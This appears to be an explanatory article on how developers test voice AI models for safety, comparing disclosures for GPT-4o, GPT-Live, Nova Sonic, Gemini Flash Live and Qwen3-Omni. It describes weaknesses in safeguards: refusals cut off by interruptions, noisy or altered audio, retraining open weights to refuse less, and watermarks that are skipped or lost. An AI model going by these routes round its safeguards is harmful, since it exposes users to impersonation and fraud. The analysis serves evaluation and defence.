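A red teamer's discovery shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. To measure frequency, OpenAI built tests around some of the failures. Software or people labelled each answer by a fixed criterion, such as whether the model had refused. OpenAI sometimes reused the red teamers' material with different voices to see whether a safeguard still worked. It also generated synthetic data targeting particular weaknesses, which a developer can use for training or testing.

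Suppose a tester gets the model to guess a stranger's religion from his accent. The developer could create 400 variations with different voices, languages and traits, train the model on half of them and test it on the rest. If it used the same examples for both, a high score might only show that the model had memorised the answers. Even with a careful split, the test covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of or found by accident.

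### Weaknesses without a failure rate

Developers report some findings without publishing measurements. Besides its anecdotal evidence about noise, echo and poor recordings, OpenAI saw GPT-4o's safety behaviour weaken when the model was interrupted while speaking, whether deliberately or not. OpenAI doesn't give a cause. One possibility is that an interruption cuts off a refusal after a word or two, so the model continues from a conversation in which it never clearly refused.

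Interruptions matter more now than in 2024 because users can talk over GPT-Live as they would in ordinary conversation. OpenAI says its red teamers tested GPT-Live with "audio-specific perturbations", but it doesn't report the results.

A developer could measure the effect of noise by playing the same difficult requests to the model twice, once clean and once with traffic or echo mixed in, and comparing the shares of unsafe answers. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on clean spoken prompts was 7%. If noise raised it to 10%, a simple comparison would need about 1,350 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. A red teamer who tries 30 noisy requests in an afternoon can't tell 7% from 10%. Tests with ordinary background noise also don't measure how well a model resists audio that people deliberately alter to get past safeguards.

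Red teamers also got GPT-4o to repeat false claims aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models do this too, but some testers worried that a voice would make the claims more convincing, especially if the user had told the model to sound emotional or emphatic. A transcript check might catch a well-known falsehood, but it would miss the tone in which the model said it.

Other testers heard the model speak foreign languages with a non-native accent, like an American reading French aloud. OpenAI saw a possible bias towards certain accents. Its usual method of scoring the transcript can't detect this problem, because the words are the same in any accent. The voice classifier might not flag it either, since the model can still be using the approved voice.

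Some early users talked to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." Such remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to study how attachment develops over longer periods. By July 2026, its tests of GPT-Live included a score for emotional reliance.

### How persuasive was the voice?

OpenAI points to its persuasion study in response to the worry about convincing falsehoods. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states with a safe Senate race, presumably so that the experiment couldn't tip a close election. Participants either listened to a recording of GPT-4o's voice or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences shifted.

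The AI recordings had 78% of the persuasive effect of the human ones, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that recordings were more persuasive than conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI recordings, which suggests that little or none of the effect lasted. It then played participants clips that argued for the other side.

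Using thresholds set in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low persuasion risk and its text just inside the medium range. OpenAI changed its method between the two studies, so the ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than text. The text study compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI articles and chatbots were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons but not overall.

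The low rating is reasonable for a single conversation, but a campaign would also consider price. If ten AI conversations cost as much as one human conversation, and each had 65% of the human effect, the campaign would get 6.5 times as much persuasion for its money, assuming the effects add up and last until people vote. The results after a week make it doubtful that the effects would last that long.

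The study also doesn't settle the red teamers' concern that people may believe a false claim more readily when they hear it than when they read it, because it compared a synthetic voice with a human one. To test that concern, researchers would have to present the same false claim as text, flat speech and emotional speech, and then correct it.

These results are also from 2024. GPT-Live can pass questions to GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o, so it may have better arguments as well as a more natural voice. OpenAI listed scams and manipulation among the subjects of GPT-Live's red teaming, but its system card has no new persuasion study. The 2024 percentages are therefore not an upper limit on how persuasive current voice models can be.

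### Testing GPT-Live without its safeguards

OpenAI had both staff and outsiders red-team GPT-Live in several languages. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or which languages they used. The testers first tried a version with no safety training, as a baseline, then ran two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. The system-level safeguards, such as the checks that can interrupt a call, were off throughout.

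This is a good way to test the training, because with the safeguards on, a tester whose call ends abruptly may not find out what the model would have said next. The baseline also helps show what the training changed. If a model already handles a request properly without safety training, the developer can spend its effort elsewhere. OpenAI used the early results this way to prioritize sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

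The results for the model alone should also set an upper limit on how often the finished product gives forbidden answers to the same requests, because safeguards that only block or interrupt speech can't add such answers. Suppose testers get a forbidden answer from the model on 2% of attempts. If the safeguards miss a tenth of those answers, the rate in the product falls to 0.2%. If they miss all of them, perhaps because the noise that confused the model also ruined the transcript, the rate stays at 2%.

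Red teaming without safeguards can't show which of these is closer to the truth, how often the safeguards interrupt harmless calls, or how much a user hears before the safeguards act. The fourth phase of GPT-4o's red teaming was more informative on these points because the testers used the actual app, although OpenAI doesn't state which live checks were running. For GPT-Live, OpenAI published no precision or recall figures for a voice classifier, so there are none to combine with the red team's results.

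OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", which in context seems to mean that the model behaved acceptably even before safety training. It might have refused to imitate people, or agreed but kept using its own voice. Both comply with the policy, but a model that tries and fails to imitate someone could become a problem if it gets better at imitation.

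The phrase doesn't mean the technology can't copy a voice. Since the July tests, OpenAI has let approved customers create GPT-Live voices from short recordings, with consent. The red team's result therefore describes how the model behaved in the setup they tested, which may not have included custom voices.

Red teaming is also a poor way to find rare accidents like the "No!" recording. If unprompted imitation occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a team that held 2,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of hearing it at least once. OpenAI could look for such accidents more efficiently by running a speaker-verification model over a very large number of generated conversations, as Kyutai did on a smaller scale with Moshi.

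OpenAI also says the later rounds confirmed that its measures against the problems it had identified are "robust". That seems too strong for emotional reliance, one of OpenAI's three priorities, even allowing for the difficulty of the production prompts, on which GPT-Live-1 scored only 0.82.

### What other developers disclose

Amazon, Google and Alibaba also publish documents about their voice models. Amazon released a technical report on Nova Sonic, its first speech-to-speech model, in April 2025 and updated it that June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight Alibaba model, which anyone can download, modify and run.

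In the table, "not reported" means the document doesn't mention the measure, though the developer may still use it. "Operator decides" means whoever runs the downloaded model can add, change or leave out the measure.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-Live | Nova Sonic | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a voice | Training and classifier, with scores | Red teaming, no scores | Red teaming, no scores | Not reported | Operator decides |
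| Identifying a speaker | Trained to refuse, with scores | Red teaming, no scores | Not reported in the main text | Not reported | Operator decides |
| Checking the words | Transcripts of both sides, no scores for the check | Inputs and outputs, use of transcripts not reported | Inputs and outputs, use of transcripts not reported | Not reported | Operator can filter text before speech |
| Checking the sound | Live voice and music checks | Not reported | Tests for drift, tone and music; live checks not reported | Not reported | Operator decides |
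| Watermark | Not reported among the safeguards | Not reported in the card; added later | In all generated speech | Not reported in the card; Google claims it elsewhere | Operator decides |

The last row shows why a missing entry is weak evidence that a company doesn't watermark its audio. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live doesn't mention a watermark, but the company began adding one about three weeks later. Google DeepMind's card for Flash Live doesn't mention one either, but Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* states that all audio from its models contains its SynthID watermark, and Google DeepMind repeats this on a product page.

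Amazon describes the widest range of tests on the sound itself. It checks whether Nova Sonic's voice keeps matching its preset profile, whether the tone is appropriate, and whether the model produces only speech, without music or sound effects. Its red teamers looked for imitation and manipulative uses of tone. OpenAI described no check on tone for GPT-4o.

However, Amazon gives no scores for any of these tests, so customers can't find out how often the model's voice changes into someone else's. Amazon does report that listeners preferred Nova Sonic's feminine American voice to GPT-4o's in 56.9% of comparisons, with 7.4% ties.

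The best evidence that it sometimes changed comes from an update to the model's successor. *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that a new version of Nova 2 Sonic in May 2026 reduced "speaker drift" by 52% on an internal set of customer service data. The earlier version must therefore have drifted. But a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of calls to about 10%, or from 0.2% to about 0.1%, and only the first would be obvious to most customers.

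The responsible AI section of Amazon's report on the Nova 2 family mentions neither drift nor watermarking. Amazon evidently still measures drift, since the release notes give a result for it. AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* also links to a separate service card, which may give more detail. The original technical report describes voice tests more fully, but it covers an outdated model, for which AWS's *Nova Sonic* gives an end-of-life date of September 14, 2026.

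Google DeepMind lists six kinds of harmful content that its safety policies are meant to prevent in Flash Live, including hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice. The list would also suit a text model. For risks and safeguards, the company refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model from which it developed Flash Live. The company does report voice-related capability scores, such as 95.9% on an audio reasoning test.

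Google discloses more about its translation model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translated voice may shift after a long pause or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Another edition, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that the voice may change gender.

In the second fault, the voice stays the same when it should change, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's classifier checks for. If a couple used the model to talk to a divorce lawyer, the lawyer might hear the husband's demands and the wife's objections in the same voice. A classifier that only compared the output with one approved voice would miss this. The check would have to identify who was speaking in the original and which voice belonged to that person.

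Outside assessments don't fill these gaps. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed GPT-4o after its text-only launch. According to OpenAI, they studied autonomy and scheming, mostly without audio. Amazon names several firms that tested the Nova 2 models, but it doesn't say which of them listened to Nova 2 Sonic.

### What an open model makes possible

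Qwen3-Omni has two main parts: the Thinker, which writes the answer as text, and the Talker, which turns that text into speech. The Qwen Team separated them so that an outside program, such as a safety filter, can change the text before the Talker speaks it. This restores the text checkpoint that older cascaded assistants had.

The Thinker also writes quickly. The Qwen Team gives a theoretical rate of 75 text tokens a second when the system handles one conversation. At that rate, the Thinker would write a batch of 100 characters, or about 23 tokens, in about 0.3 seconds. If a filter took another 0.3 seconds, the user would wait about 0.6 seconds longer for the first words, compared with 2.5 seconds in the earlier example of checking a speech model's first batch.

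The design still lacks the cascade's other advantage, a speaking component that never receives the user's voice. Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives features of the audio, partly so that a translation can preserve the speaker's rhythm and timbre. This gives it information it could use to copy the user's voice, and filtering the text wouldn't prevent that.

A text filter also relies on the Talker saying what the Thinker wrote. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way of aligning text and speech that reduces skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers. Amazon's May 2026 update made Nova 2 Sonic more accurate at reading out prices, addresses and phone numbers. If a model drops "not" from "do not take both tablets", the speech is dangerous even though the filter approved safe text. Developers still have to transcribe the audio and compare it with the text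 to catch such errors.

The Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni's Talker to adopt specific voices. Qwen3.5-Omni can clone a voice from a sample the user supplies. The Talker's system prompt can contain a written description of the target voice or a series of audio codes. GPT-4o also takes its voice from a sample, but only one that OpenAI has approved.

Readers can learn little about these differences from published refusal scores. On a spoken version of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the Qwen Team reports 99.3% for the standard Qwen3-Omni, 98.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and 98.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models much, and a model can refuse every harmful request while speaking in the wrong voice. An operator can also retrain a model with open weights to refuse less.

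### What a watermark adds

A watermark becomes useful once somebody has saved the audio, because none of the live checks work after that. OpenAI now marks GPT-Live's speech with SynthID, which Google developed. Amazon watermarks all of Nova Sonic's speech and said it would release a public detection tool after the launch.

A simple textbook method shows how a watermark can be both faint and detectable. (It isn't necessarily what Google or Amazon uses.) The developer generates a secret series w of random values, each +1 or −1, and adds a very quiet copy of it to the speech x:

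y = x + αw

The detector multiplies each sample of the recording by the matching value of w and takes the average. In speech without the watermark, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. In marked speech, the average is close to α. The random variation around it shrinks as the number of samples n grows, so the strength of the signal, measured in standard deviations, is

z = α√n / σ

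where σ is the typical size of the speech samples. Suppose the watermark has 1% of the amplitude of the speech, so α/σ = 0.01, and the recording has 24,000 samples a second. The detector reports a watermark when the measured value exceeds 4, which gives a false alarm on about three in 100,000 unmarked clips.

| Length of clip | Expected signal z | Share of marked clips detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 | Under 1% |
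| 10 seconds | 4.9 | About 82% |
| 20 seconds | 6.9 | Over 99% |

Short clips are a problem for watermarking, as they are for speaker verification. A louder watermark would help, but listeners might hear it. Watermarks are harder to detect in real recordings than in this example because phone networks compress the sound, and people may play a clip through a loudspeaker and record it again. Amazon says it regularly checks that its watermark survives transformations, but it doesn't report which ones or how often the watermark is lost.

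Even perfect watermark detection wouldn't show whether a voice was authorized. If GPT-Live imitated a user by accident, the imitation would presumably carry the same watermark as its normal speech. A bank's assistant and a fraudster's imitation of it could also use the same watermarked product. A positive result shows that the audio came from a system that uses the watermark, which would help someone trying to prove that she never left a particular voicemail.

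Failing to find a watermark proves much less than finding one. The clip may be too short, compression may have damaged the watermark, or the speech may come from a tool that never added one. Anyone running an open-weight model can skip a watermarking step that comes after the speech is generated. Detection would help a person on a live call with someone imitating her grandson only if the phone checked the audio during the call, before she agreed to send money.
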